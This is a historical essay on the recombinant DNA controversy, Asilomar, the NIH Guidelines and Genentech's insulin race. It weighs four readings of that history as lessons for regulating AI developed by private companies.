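# Commercial biotechnology after Asilomar as a precedent for privately led AI

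## Recombinant DNA, the Asilomar conference and the first safety rules

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy it or make a protein from it. Biologists in California worked out a practical way to do this in the early 1970s, and the commercial biotechnology industry grew out of their method. Some of the same scientists thought the work might be dangerous. In 1974 they asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 they met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on terms for resuming them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned those terms into detailed safety rules. The rules bound only researchers who took federal money, so companies were free to ignore them. That gap is why the episode interests people who think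 about artificial intelligence, which private companies lead.

### How a bacterium copies a foreign gene

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for a protein. To study a gene, or to obtain its protein in quantity, biologists need many identical copies of the gene, which bacteria are good at making. They usually use *Escherichia coli* (E. coli), which can divide about every twenty minutes. Besides its main chromosome, an E. coli cell often carries plasmids, small loops of DNA that it also copies when it divides. A plasmid can therefore serve as a carrier, or "vector", for a gene from another source.

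Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, and Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describe much the same procedure. The biologist extracts plasmids, which are loops of DNA, from E. coli and opens them with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA only at a particular short sequence. The same enzyme cuts up DNA from another organism, such as a frog. Some of these enzymes, including EcoRI, which set off the controversy, cut the two strands of the double helix a few letters apart. This leaves a short single-stranded tail, called a "sticky end", at every cut, and all the tails match because the enzyme always cuts at the same sequence. When the opened plasmids and the frog fragments mix in a test tube, some pair up, and a second enzyme, a ligase, seals the joins.

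The biologist then puts the enlarged plasmids back into E. coli. Few cells take one up, but if the plasmid also carries a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, a dose of that antibiotic kills the cells that have no plasmid. Each survivor grows into a colony of identical cells, called a clone, and the biologist picks out a clone that holds the frog gene. Talbot, an NIH official, put the added DNA in such a bacterium at less than one part in a thousand. If the cell also uses the new gene, it makes the protein that gene encodes, which is how bacteria came to produce human insulin.

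The choice of E. coli also caused the worry, because strains of it live in the human intestine and exchange plasmids with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981, recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that one group of scientists listed three ways a piece of animal DNA might do harm. The bacterium might make something toxic from it, the DNA might make the bacterium more virulent or able to live in new places, or the DNA might pass into a plant or animal and change that organism's cells. Cancer was the most alarming case of the third kind, because many laboratories wanted to work with viruses that cause tumours in animals. Many molecular biologists also had only rudimentary training in handling germs, and people transferred cultures by sucking them into a pipette with a cotton plug between the liquid and their mouths.

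### From a telephone call to a moratorium

The first objection to recombinant DNA work concerned an experiment that nobody had yet done. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, described her laboratory's plans at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Berg's group meant to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and then put the hybrid into E. coli. Robert Pollack, an instructor at the workshop, telephoned Berg to object. The fear was that a gut bacterium carrying this DNA might give people cancer (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*). Some evidence suggested otherwise, since millions of people had received early batches of polio vaccine contaminated with SV40 and showed no sign of unusual cancer rates. But nobody could rule the danger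 out, and that autumn Berg postponed the E. coli part of the work.

Berg then organised a first, much less famous meeting at Asilomar in January 1973, where about 100 scientists reviewed the tumour viruses and found no evidence that any had caused cancer in people. Meanwhile, Herbert Boyer, in San Francisco, and Stanley Cohen, at Stanford, used EcoRI to join two plasmids, each with resistance to a different antibiotic, and showed that E. coli would accept the combined plasmid. This was an easy alternative to Berg's cumbersome method.

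Boyer described it in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal specialist meeting in New Hampshire. Two listeners asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour, the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences asking for a committee on the problem. They also agreed to publish the letter, and *Science* printed it in September. The Academy asked Berg to take charge.

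Berg's committee replied in July 1974 with what people still call the Berg letter: Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Its eleven signatories included Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- Type 1: making plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria did not already have.
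- Type 2: linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA that can copy itself.

The 1974 letter "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" urged caution with animal DNA, asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. It acknowledged that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that worthwhile research would suffer.

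Nobody had the power to enforce the pause, but it held everywhere, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It probably helped that few laboratories could yet do the work and that their leaders met often. The pause was also short, lasting about seven months from the letter to the conference.

### Asilomar, February 1975

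About 150 scientists, some 90 of them American, came to Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg settled the invitation list himself. Nearly all the guests worked in universities or public laboratories, though the participant list that Fredrickson reprints also has a few researchers from industry, including some from Merck, General Electric, Searle and a Roche institute. Boyer and Cohen both spoke on the first evening; Stanford had applied for a patent on their method the previous November. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed nothing until the conference ended.

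Three working groups had prepared proposals, and the arguments over them were bad-tempered. The plasmid group wanted an elaborate scale of precautions. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now called for an end to the moratorium without such restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked which members of the plasmid group had ever handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. Science for the People, an activist group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate this work alone and that the public must take part, but the conference did not formally discuss it.

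Two things moved the meeting towards agreement. Sydney Brenner, from Cambridge in England, championed the use of bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter less. This approach became known as biological containment. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers discussed negligence, strict liability and the possibility that the secretary of labor might end up writing the rules, and the scientists resolved to finish the rules themselves. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and just before lunch on the last day Berg put it to a show of hands. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and Cohen, who protested that he could not support a text he had not seen.

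The published version, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, allowed most work to resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk on a four-level scale. It deferred a few experiments, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs. The organisers also warned that serious problems might arise when industry, medicine and agriculture applied the method on a large scale. They wanted research on how modified organisms survive in the outside world before that happened.

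Biological weapons were one of two subjects left off the agenda. The organisers feared an alarmist reaction and argued that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already dealt with the matter, although they knew that many participants were worried about it, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). The convention, a treaty between states, did not take effect until 26 March 1975, a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, thinks the discussion was poorer for the absence of Matthew Meselson, the molecular biologist who campaigned against such weapons.

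The other omission was human genetic engineering. It had been central to public argument about the new biology at the start of the decade, and shortly before the conference a Wisconsin man, Kenneth Quade, wrote to Berg to press him on it. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, traces how American attention moved after Asilomar to accidental releases and to who should regulate laboratories.

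Policy writers now use the term "dual use" for knowledge or tools that have beneficial uses but can also cause serious harm, by accident or by intent. Recombinant DNA fits the definition, but the Asilomar scientists dealt only with accidents. Their successors also left deliberate misuse aside. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982) notes that in June 1982 the NIH's advisory committee declined to add a ban on using the technique for biological weapons, again because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention covered it.

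### The NIH Guidelines of June 1976

The NIH had established the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974 in response to the Berg letter. The committee first met the day after Asilomar closed and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. Its members, at first all scientists, then spent most of 1975 writing a permanent version with little data to go on. Fredrickson, the NIH director, remarks drily in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they finally succeeded in "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". After a public hearing, he issued the NIH Guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar terms, as the National Institutes of Health (1976) stressed in announcing them.

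The rules prohibited experiments with DNA from the more dangerous pathogens or with genes for very potent toxins such as botulinum, and any deliberate release of a recombinant organism into the environment. They also required researchers to stay under 10 litres of culture when the recombinant DNA was known to make a harmful product, though the RAC could grant exceptions for work of direct benefit to society.

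Everything else needed a combination of two kinds of precaution. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory, and it came in four levels:

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice, as in a hospital diagnostic laboratory |
| P2 | The same, plus safety cabinets for certain operations, such as those likely to throw fine droplets into the air |
| P3 | The same, plus lower air pressure than in the rest of the building, so that air flows into the laboratory and not out |
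| P4 | An isolated facility with airlocks and exit showers, where scientists work through glove ports in airtight cabinets |

Biological containment, which Brenner had championed at Asilomar, came in three levels named after E. coli K-12, a laboratory strain that does not normally settle in the human bowel. EK1 meant ordinary K-12 with approved plasmids or viruses as vectors. EK2 required biologists to weaken the bacterium or the vector, for example by making the cells depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature, until no more than about one cell in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals.

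The required combination depended on where the foreign DNA came from. In Singer's example, a researcher who wanted to insert random fragments of a bird's whole DNA needed P3 and EK2. If the researcher instead used a single fragment that was 99% pure and shown to be free of harmful genes, the requirement dropped by one step on either scale. Primate DNA, including human DNA, had the strictest requirements, P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, because it might carry viruses or active genes that affect people. No EK3 system existed at the start of 1977, so the work had to be done in one of the few P4 laboratories. This soon mattered a great deal to the groups racing to make human insulin.

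The scientist in charge had most of the day-to-day responsibility, which included estimating the hazard and choosing the precautions. A local committee at each institution, later called the institutional biosafety committee, inspected and certified the facilities. NIH reviewers checked the scientist's judgement when they read the grant application, and disputes could go to the RAC. From 1979 each local committee had to include at least two outsiders to represent the surrounding community, and the RAC grew to 25 voting members, at least six of them knowledgeable about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

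The framers deliberately set the levels high, expecting to lower them as evidence came in, and they did. In 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn K-12 into a pathogen. By July 1981, the NIH had exempted work with K-12, which was the host in about 80% of studies, according to Johnson.

### A guideline is not a regulation

The 1976 rules were conditions on NIH grants. A researcher who broke them risked losing federal support, but they carried no penalty for someone who had none. The NIH had no power to issue regulations for laboratories in general. A regulation, which an agency issues under powers granted by statute, binds everyone the statute covers, and a court can punish those who break it. Fredrickson called the NIH rules "guidelines, not regulations, which have more of the force of law". Most of the verbs were "should",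 with a few instances of "shall" added after the public hearing.

Fredrickson favored the weaker form because he expected new information to arrive quickly and wanted to be able to update the rules without the formal procedures of the regulatory agencies. But the first version contained no procedure for its own revision and stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years, so the gain in flexibility was slow to appear.

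The other federal agencies that paid for such research soon adopted the same rules for their own grantees. Private companies remained outside, and Congress never passed a law to bring them in. The industry took shape within a few years:

- 1976: Herbert Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson found Genentech.
- 1978: Genentech and its academic partners make human insulin in E. coli.
- 1980: Genentech sells shares to the public.
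- 1982: The US Food and Drug Administration approves human insulin made in bacteria.

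## Four readings of what the biotechnology precedent shows

People who cite the early years of genetic engineering draw conflicting lessons from them. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, described three competing stories at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar. In the self-governance reading, scientists behaved responsibly and set a good example. In the overreaction reading, they needlessly disrupted their own field. In the commercial capture reading, a small group served its own interests by preventing outside control. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) offers a fourth, the binding rules reading, in which enforceable city laws helped the industry grow.

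### Self-governance

The scientists who first raised the alarm about recombinant DNA were for decades the chief defenders of how they had handled the issue. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, stress that researchers everywhere observed the 1974 pause, although many doubted the need for it. By 1995, scientists had done millions of experiments with the technique, and nobody had documented a public health hazard from it. Berg and Singer also count the United States' avoidance of a restrictive national law as a benefit.

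Berg and Singer admit that the colleagues who saw no danger in 1975 were right, but nobody had the data to show it then. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, makes a similar argument in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir of the controversy. Biologists already knew that infectious microbes and tumour viruses could harm laboratory workers, and they could not reliably estimate what the new combinations might do. Walters thinks the precautions delayed research by two or three years at most. He also thinks the scientists' openness won them public confidence, whereas officials lost it by falsely reassuring people about the blood supply in the early years of AIDS.

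This account is also favorable to companies. Around 1980, firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily sent proposals to the RAC, which also wrote safety guidance for large-scale production. Fredrickson encouraged the committee to do this until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other agencies could build up their own oversight.

Walters grants that the guest list at Asilomar was narrow and the meeting semi-private, but notes that the RAC afterwards met in public and published its records. Berg and Singer say the organisers deliberately left ethics off the agenda because time was short and the applications were still speculative. They recommend their approach to regulators in other fields, who they think often wait for a disaster before acting or keep strict rules long after a risk has proved minimal. In *Self-Regulation of Science* (2016), Baskin, Gatter and colleagues also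 conclude from the history of the first NIH Guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves, even though safety lapses in 2014 at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suggest otherwise.

The lesson for AI would be that developers can protect the public without new legislation if they disclose their worries early, pause together and revise their own rules as they learn. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* presents the biotechnology industry as such a model. It also includes a caution from Berg, who noted that most recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s worked in public institutions and so could meet and speak freely.

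### Commercial capture

The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, the historian Susan Wright and J. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the politics of biology, argue that experts reduced a social question to a technical one and that commercial interests then shaped the policy.

*CRISPR Democracy*, which Hurlbut wrote with Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha for *Issues in Science and Technology* in 2015, explains how the narrowing worked. The public might have wanted to discuss whether anyone should engineer living things, who would profit and who would decide, but the scientists at Asilomar discussed containment. Because containment was a technical matter, the scientists stayed in charge. Anyone who raised a wider objection then seemed not to understand the science.

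Some people objected at the time. Alexander Capron, a law professor who spoke at the conference, told the scientists that weighing risks against benefits was a social decision they were not competent to make, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The critics also question the organisers' motives. One organiser, David Baltimore, told an audience at MIT in 1974 that the coming meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", according to an article that GMWatch reposted.

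Commercial interest was there almost from the start. *CRISPR Democracy* notes that the people who wrote the recommendations stood to gain most from permissive rules. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes an early gene-splicing experiment that both alarmed biologists and encouraged entrepreneurs. Wright (1994), in *Molecular Politics*, presents American and British policy from 1972 to 1982 as a struggle among corporations, scientists, universities, trade unions and public interest groups. The direction of the argument is clear from chapter titles such as "Derailing Legislation", which covers 1977 and 1978, and "Dismantling the National Institutes of Health Controls", which begins in 1979. Krimsky had sat on a citizens' board that reviewed the research for Cambridge, Massachusetts. He later urged officials there to make up for the gap in the federal rules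 by having companies pay for state-certified consultants to check their wastewater.

Hurlbut also argues that self-regulation eventually fails even to win trust. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) accepts that it may secure public acquiescence and scientific freedom for a while, but argues that it has ultimately produced "reactive distrust". *CRISPR Democracy* uses genetically modified crops as its main example. Asilomar had left out questions about patents, farmers and biodiversity, and disputes over them later led to consumer boycotts, wrecked research plots and a case at the World Trade Organization. The paper therefore rejects the absence of a national law as a measure of success. It also asks who benefits, noting that some Americans still cannot afford insulin decades after Genentech made the human form in bacteria. Hurlbut sees the same attitude to regulation in the debate over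 gene editing. Slides by Hurlbut (2019) quote Baltimore, who chaired two international summits on the subject, as saying of this fast-moving science that "to make rules is probably not a good idea".

On this reading, AI companies that define risk as a technical problem and offer to manage it themselves are also deciding who profits and who has a say, and the public should make those decisions.

### Binding rules

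Scheffler, a historian at MIT, studies how cities regulated biotechnology companies. Historians have usually looked for regulation in Washington, where Congress passed no law, and concluded that companies escaped it. But Massachusetts cities have broad powers to prevent threats to public health, and these apply equally to companies and to universities with federal grants. In 1977 Cambridge used those powers to turn the NIH Guidelines, with some stricter additions, into local law. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had their own rules, and the area had become the densest centre of biotechnology in the world.

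Scheffler explains that venture capitalists wanted their money spent on scientists rather than buildings, so a young company needed a bank loan to build a laboratory. The laboratory could cost four times as much as ordinary office space and was hard to convert to another use if the company failed. Lenders worried that public opposition might delay a project or that a city might change its requirements years later. An ordinance that spelled out the requirements turned this open-ended political risk into a known cost. Banks and landlords asked the Cambridge authorities for proof that a company had gone through the approval process.

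This would explain why local rules multiplied as fears about safety faded. Scheffler says in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) that left-wing activists and populist mayors asked for the rules at first, and the state's biotechnology association and property developers did later.

Executives complained about local rules at the time. A lawyer for Genentech said in 1982 that "Draconian" measures would not serve the industry. Scheffler thinks scholars have believed such statements too readily and have assumed that companies shared university scientists' view of regulation. The scientists resented oversight by city officials with no technical expertise, whereas companies and their backers came to value predictability. Scheffler accepts that some Californian firms sought lenient towns and that other regions probably followed a different path from Boston's.

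Others have reached similar conclusions. Maryann Feldman, who studies how industries cluster, has suggested that local regulation was an important part of biotechnology's growth around Boston, and Cambridge Day credits Cambridge's hearings and ordinance with leading to the city's biotechnology boom. Much of Scheffler's reasoning about local law also applies to federal statutes on drugs, pesticides and the environment, which bind companies however they are funded.

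If the same holds for AI, clear and stable laws could both protect the public and make it easier for companies to raise money and build.

### Overreaction

James Watson soon thought himself a "jackass" for signing the Berg letter, according to Distillations. By 1977 he was calling the affair "hopelessly overblown" and comparing it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. He thought scientists had frightened themselves with imagined dangers and were prescribing precautions against risks they could not measure. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, has also argued that the hazards were conjectural.

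On this view, the warning itself caused much of the damage. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, worried that the debate would disturb the public unnecessarily and lead to restrictions on research in general. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills. One proposal would have punished violators with prison and fines of up to $50,000, and Kennedy wanted a national commission made up mostly of non-scientists to license laboratories. None became law, but fighting them took years of scientists' time. Even Berg told a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". In February 1978 he drafted, but never published, an update to his 1974 letter, noting that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm to people or the environment.

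The Asilomar restrictions also limited experiments so severely, Fredrickson writes, that they hampered efforts to determine the actual risks. In 1980 and 1981 some of the Asilomar organisers supported proposals to abolish the RAC and make the remaining rules voluntary. Someone who shares Watson's view would see this as an admission that the rules had been unnecessary, while someone who follows Wright's account would look to the industry that had grown up in the meantime. Berg and Singer themselves complain of one lasting effect, which is that regulators in 1995 still demanded more of crops with a few precisely known genetic changes than of conventionally bred crops, which were likely to contain unknown ones.

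*Regulators almost killed biotech before it began* (Klee, 2025) extends the argument to business. Drawing on Sally Smith Hughes's history of Genentech, Klee argues that large drug companies stayed away from recombinant human insulin because regulators could easily target them. University teams had to work in scarce high-security laboratories as a condition of their federal money. Genentech had private money and a warehouse in South San Francisco, so it largely avoided both problems. Klee concludes that regulation almost destroyed Genentech and that the company succeeded in large part by dodging the rules. Patients stood to benefit from the new insulin because the insulin then on sale came from pigs and cows and was more likely to cause allergic reactions.

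On this reading of the history, AI regulators should wait for evidence of harm, because rules against imagined dangers can keep useful products from people who need them.

### Where the readings disagree about facts

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much say the public should have in research. But the readings also imply different answers to questions that historical evidence can help settle. Some proponents do not address every question below, so some of the answers are inferences from their general positions.

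| Question | One answer | A contrary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the safety rules hold up the race to make human insulin? | Yes, badly, except for the company they did not bind (overreaction) | Only modestly, and the caution was reasonable (self-governance) |
| Did companies follow the NIH Guidelines when no law required it? | Yes (self-governance) | Only as far as it suited them (commercial capture) |
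| Did binding rules in Cambridge and Britain drive companies away? | Yes, companies preferred places with fewer rules (overreaction) | No, clear rules helped them to settle and build (binding rules) |
| Could the owners of gene-splicing patents have made companies follow safety rules? | Yes, by writing the rules into licences (self-governance) | Not reliably, because the owners also wanted income (commercial capture) |
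| Did owning company shares affect scientists' advice on risk? | Yes (commercial capture) | No, their advice changed because the evidence did (self-governance) |
| Did commercial money make molecular biologists more secretive? | Yes, and it weakened public oversight (commercial capture) | Perhaps, but not about safety (self-governance) |
| What did lawsuits over field trials of "ice-minus", a bacterium altered to protect crops from frost, achieve? | They forced a proper review of the risks (binding rules) | They delayed harmless tests (overreaction) |
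| Did the US government leave serious gaps in 1986 when it chose to regulate biotechnology products under existing laws? | Yes, research and wider social questions escaped scrutiny (commercial capture) | No, a product is no riskier because genetic engineering made it (overreaction) |
| Are voluntary rules enough for private laboratories and companies that sell made-to-order DNA? | Yes, if scientists keep them up to date (self-governance) | No, some companies will ignore rules that nobody can enforce (binding rules) |
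| Did the need for drug approval restrain companies more than the NIH Guidelines did? | Yes, because companies could not sell a drug without it (binding rules) | No, scientists' and companies' own caution mattered more (self-governance) |

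## How the safety rules shaped the race to make insulin

According to Genentech's *Cloning Insulin*, making one pound of insulin in the 1970s took the pancreas glands of 23,500 pigs and cattle. Eli Lilly, which made most of the American supply, needed 56 million animals a year to meet demand. Bacteria that made the human hormone would end this dependence on slaughterhouses. Three teams tried to produce them: Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard, a group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) under Howard Goodman and William Rutter, and Genentech, which at first had no laboratory. Genentech won in August 1978. The NIH Guidelines hindered both university groups much more than they hindered Genentech, but they probably affected the result less than some accounts suggest.

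### A company without a laboratory

Robert Swanson was in his late twenties and had recently lost his job at Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm. He asked Herbert Boyer, the UCSF biochemist who had helped to invent gene splicing, for ten minutes of his time, and they talked for hours in a San Francisco bar. *In Pursuit of Unicorns* (Harris, 2024) dates the meeting to mid-1975, while Dorey (1999), writing in the *Wall Street Journal* after Swanson's death, dates it to January 1976. On 7 April 1976 Swanson and Boyer each put in $500 and incorporated Genentech. Kleiner Perkins then invested $100,000 for a quarter of the company.

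Thomas Perkins, a partner in the firm, invested only after changing the business plan. The founders had wanted to equip a laboratory and hire scientists, at an estimated cost of $3 million. Perkins persuaded them to pay two existing institutions to do the experiments instead, which cut the estimate to $250,000. City of Hope, a medical centre near Los Angeles, would make a gene, and Boyer's university laboratory would put it into bacteria. Genentech at that stage was "Bob Swanson and a checkbook, sitting in our office", as Perkins recalls in a film transcribed in SKMurphy's *Something Ventured* (2016).

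Arthur Riggs, a molecular biologist, and Keiichi Itakura, a chemist who specialised in making DNA, did the work at City of Hope. They were already applying to the NIH for money to put an artificial hormone gene into bacteria when Boyer phoned to ask if they wanted to work on insulin. Riggs told the historian Sally Smith Hughes in 2005 that the NIH rejected the application. Its reviewers thought the project could not possibly succeed in three years and called it "just an intellectual exercise". By then Riggs and Itakura had agreed to work with Genentech, which paid for the research and promised City of Hope a royalty on any resulting patents. Riggs doubts that they would have succeeded without that money.

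### Two university teams under the rules

The university groups obtained their genes from animal tissue. A cell that makes insulin first copies the insulin gene into messenger RNA, which carries the instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery. Biologists extract this RNA from the pancreas and use an enzyme called reverse transcriptase to copy it back into DNA. They then clone the DNA in E. coli and search the colonies for the insulin gene. But the extract also contains RNA from many other genes, so nobody knows at the start which DNA each bacterium has received. The NIH Guidelines required a P4 laboratory for this work when the tissue was human.

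Gilbert had the added problem of being in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city had imposed a moratorium on some of this research in 1976. The historian Doogab Yi writes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (*Journal of the History of Biology*) that Gilbert's group went to a P4 laboratory in Britain but got no further there than cloning rat genes.

The UCSF group also started with rats, because the requirements for rat DNA were lower. Work with rat DNA needed a P3 laboratory and a weakened system of bacterium and plasmid that the NIH had certified as safe. The RAC had to approve a plasmid before the NIH director certified it. In January 1977 the RAC had approved pBR322, a new plasmid from Boyer's laboratory, but the director had not yet certified it. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher under Goodman, used it anyway to clone the rat insulin gene, in experiments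 that ran from 16 January to 3 March.

This may well have been a mistake. Mary Betlach, who worked on plasmids in Boyer's laboratory, knew that pBR322 needed both approval and certification. But people kept calling to ask about it, and when she was busy she would answer, "It's approved, it's approved!" (Betlach, in *Early Cloning and Recombinant DNA Technology at Herbert W. Boyer's UCSF Laboratory*). A caller could easily have taken that as permission, although the certificate didn't come until July.

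The team's actions after discovering the error are harder to excuse. Yi, citing a report that UCSF prepared for the NIH, writes that the scientists knew of the breach by 4 February and kept working with the clones until they had shown that one contained the insulin sequence. According to another account, they learned of it only on 1 March. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, eighteen days after even the later date. Yet when the story came out that autumn, *DNA Violations* (1977), an article in the Harvard student newspaper, reported the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error.

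The group repeated the experiment with an older plasmid, pMB9, and published the result in *Science*. Some colleagues doubted this account because the group had finished only three weeks after the NIH certified pMB9. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) noted that a Harvard group was taking much longer on similar work. Betlach finds the speed believable because the experiments were quick and Ullrich had all the materials and "worked night and day".

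The breach put nobody in danger, as far as anyone knows. But it happened in a university laboratory covered by the NIH Guidelines, and it came to light because UCSF looked into rumours, not through an inspection. Ullrich was not unusual in being vague about the requirements. A writer who spent 95 days in Boyer's laboratory at about this time reported that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The self-governance reading relies on scientists' willingness to follow rules they had helped to write, and competition seems to have weakened that willingness in this case.

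### Building a gene from chemicals

Riggs and Itakura needed no human tissue. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a gene specifies each amino acid with a "codon" of three DNA letters. If chemists know the order of the amino acids in a hormone, they can work backwards to a DNA sequence that encodes it and then make that DNA in the laboratory. The team tried this first on somatostatin, a hormone much smaller than insulin:

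1. **Choosing the hormone.** Somatostatin has only 14 amino acids, and a very sensitive test could detect it. Swanson worried that it had no proven commercial value, and Boyer had to talk him round.
2. **Designing the gene.** Most amino acids have several possible codons. The team chose those that E. coli uses often, so their gene differed from the human one but encoded the same hormone. Fourteen amino acids need 42 letters, plus signals for the start and the end.
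3. **Making the DNA.** Itakura used a fast method that left many of the molecules slightly damaged.
4. **Putting it into bacteria.** Herbert Heyneker and Francisco Bolivar, in Boyer's laboratory, spliced the gene into a plasmid beside a promoter, a stretch of DNA that E. coli uses to switch on one of its own genes.
5. **Recovering the hormone.** The bacterium made somatostatin with a piece of bacterial protein attached. Chemists then cut the two apart in a test tube.

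The third step worked because of the fourth. Dennis Kleid, who later joined Genentech, had once spent six months making a piece of DNA 12 letters long by an older and purer method. The faster chemistry might produce only one perfect molecule in a hundred, but gene splicing made that good enough. Each colony of bacteria copies a single molecule, so the biologists could pick a colony with a correct one and let it multiply (Kleid).

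The method also removed the main reason for strict containment. Itakura's DNA had a known sequence, so it could not contain hidden viruses or harmful genes, the risk that had put human DNA under P4. The one remaining possible danger was that the bacteria might get into someone's gut and produce an active hormone there.

Riggs says that the controversy over recombinant DNA influenced the team's decision to change how they made somatostatin. They had first meant to make the hormone on its own. When the promoter did not fit as expected, one workaround would have left eight or ten extra amino acids on the front of the hormone. Riggs realised that this was an advantage, because somatostatin does not work with anything attached to that end. The bacteria would make a harmless product, and the chemists could activate it later by cutting at methionine, an amino acid they had placed at the join.

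Swanson and Boyer came to City of Hope to celebrate the first test, but it found no somatostatin. Riggs concluded that E. coli had broken down the short protein as fast as it made it. For the second attempt, Heyneker moved the somatostatin gene to the far end of the gene for beta-galactosidase, a very large bacterial protein, so that the hormone would form as its tail. Two or three months later, the test was positive.

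The president of the National Academy of Sciences announced the result to a Senate subcommittee on 2 November 1977, while Congress was debating bills to control the research. The paper appeared in *Science* in December.

### From somatostatin to insulin

Somatostatin never became a product, but it gave Swanson something to show investors the following April, according to Genentech's *Proof of Concept*. Genentech now had its own laboratory and had hired Kleid and a younger colleague, David Goeddel. Insulin was a larger job because it consists of two chains, of 21 and 30 amino acids. The chemists at City of Hope built a separate gene for each chain. The biologists attached each gene to the one for beta-galactosidase, as they had with somatostatin, and put the two into separate bacteria. They then cut the chains free, purified them and joined them in a test tube.

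On 24 August 1978 this gave them about 20 billionths of a gram of human insulin. Eli Lilly signed an agreement with Genentech the next day to develop it, and the companies announced the news at a press conference on 6 September 1978. Yi gives the year as 1979, but this must be a slip, because Yansura, a Genentech scientist whom Hughes interviewed, places the press conference in 1978, and Science News' *Human Insulin* (1978) appeared ten days after it. The insulin took four years to reach pharmacies. A City of Hope diabetes specialist had thought it might take two to five, though Lilly would not commit to a date (Time's *With a little help from E. coli*).

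Genentech sold shares to the public on 14 October 1980 at $35 each, and within twenty minutes they were trading at $88, as Harris recounts. The sale raised over $38 million, according to Sally Smith Hughes's history of the company, although Genentech had no products on the market and no substantial profit. Cetus, an older Californian company that had taken up gene splicing only after Genentech's founding, raised $108 million the following year.

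### A safer method or a gap in the rules?

There are two ways to interpret Genentech's victory. One is that the rules steered the company towards a safer method, as good safety rules should. The other is that they held back the university teams and rewarded Genentech for finding a way to avoid the restrictions.

Yi leans towards the second account, in which Boyer turned to artificial genes because he had seen breaches of the rules derail other projects and did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. Yi also quotes Riggs's remark about a change of plan, but in the interview Riggs is talking about making the hormone in an inactive form, not about the choice of artificial DNA. Riggs and Itakura had started thinking about an artificial somatostatin gene in 1975, after showing that a short piece of artificial bacterial DNA worked inside E. coli. They agreed to work with Genentech in about April or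 May 1976, before the NIH issued its Guidelines in June and well before the UCSF breach. Boyer knew that strict rules were coming, which may have made the idea more attractive to him, but the idea came from City of Hope's earlier research.

This also weakens the first interpretation. If the method was older than the rules, the rules cannot have led anyone to invent it. The inactive hormone is the best evidence that the rules steered the research, but a technical problem prompted even that idea.

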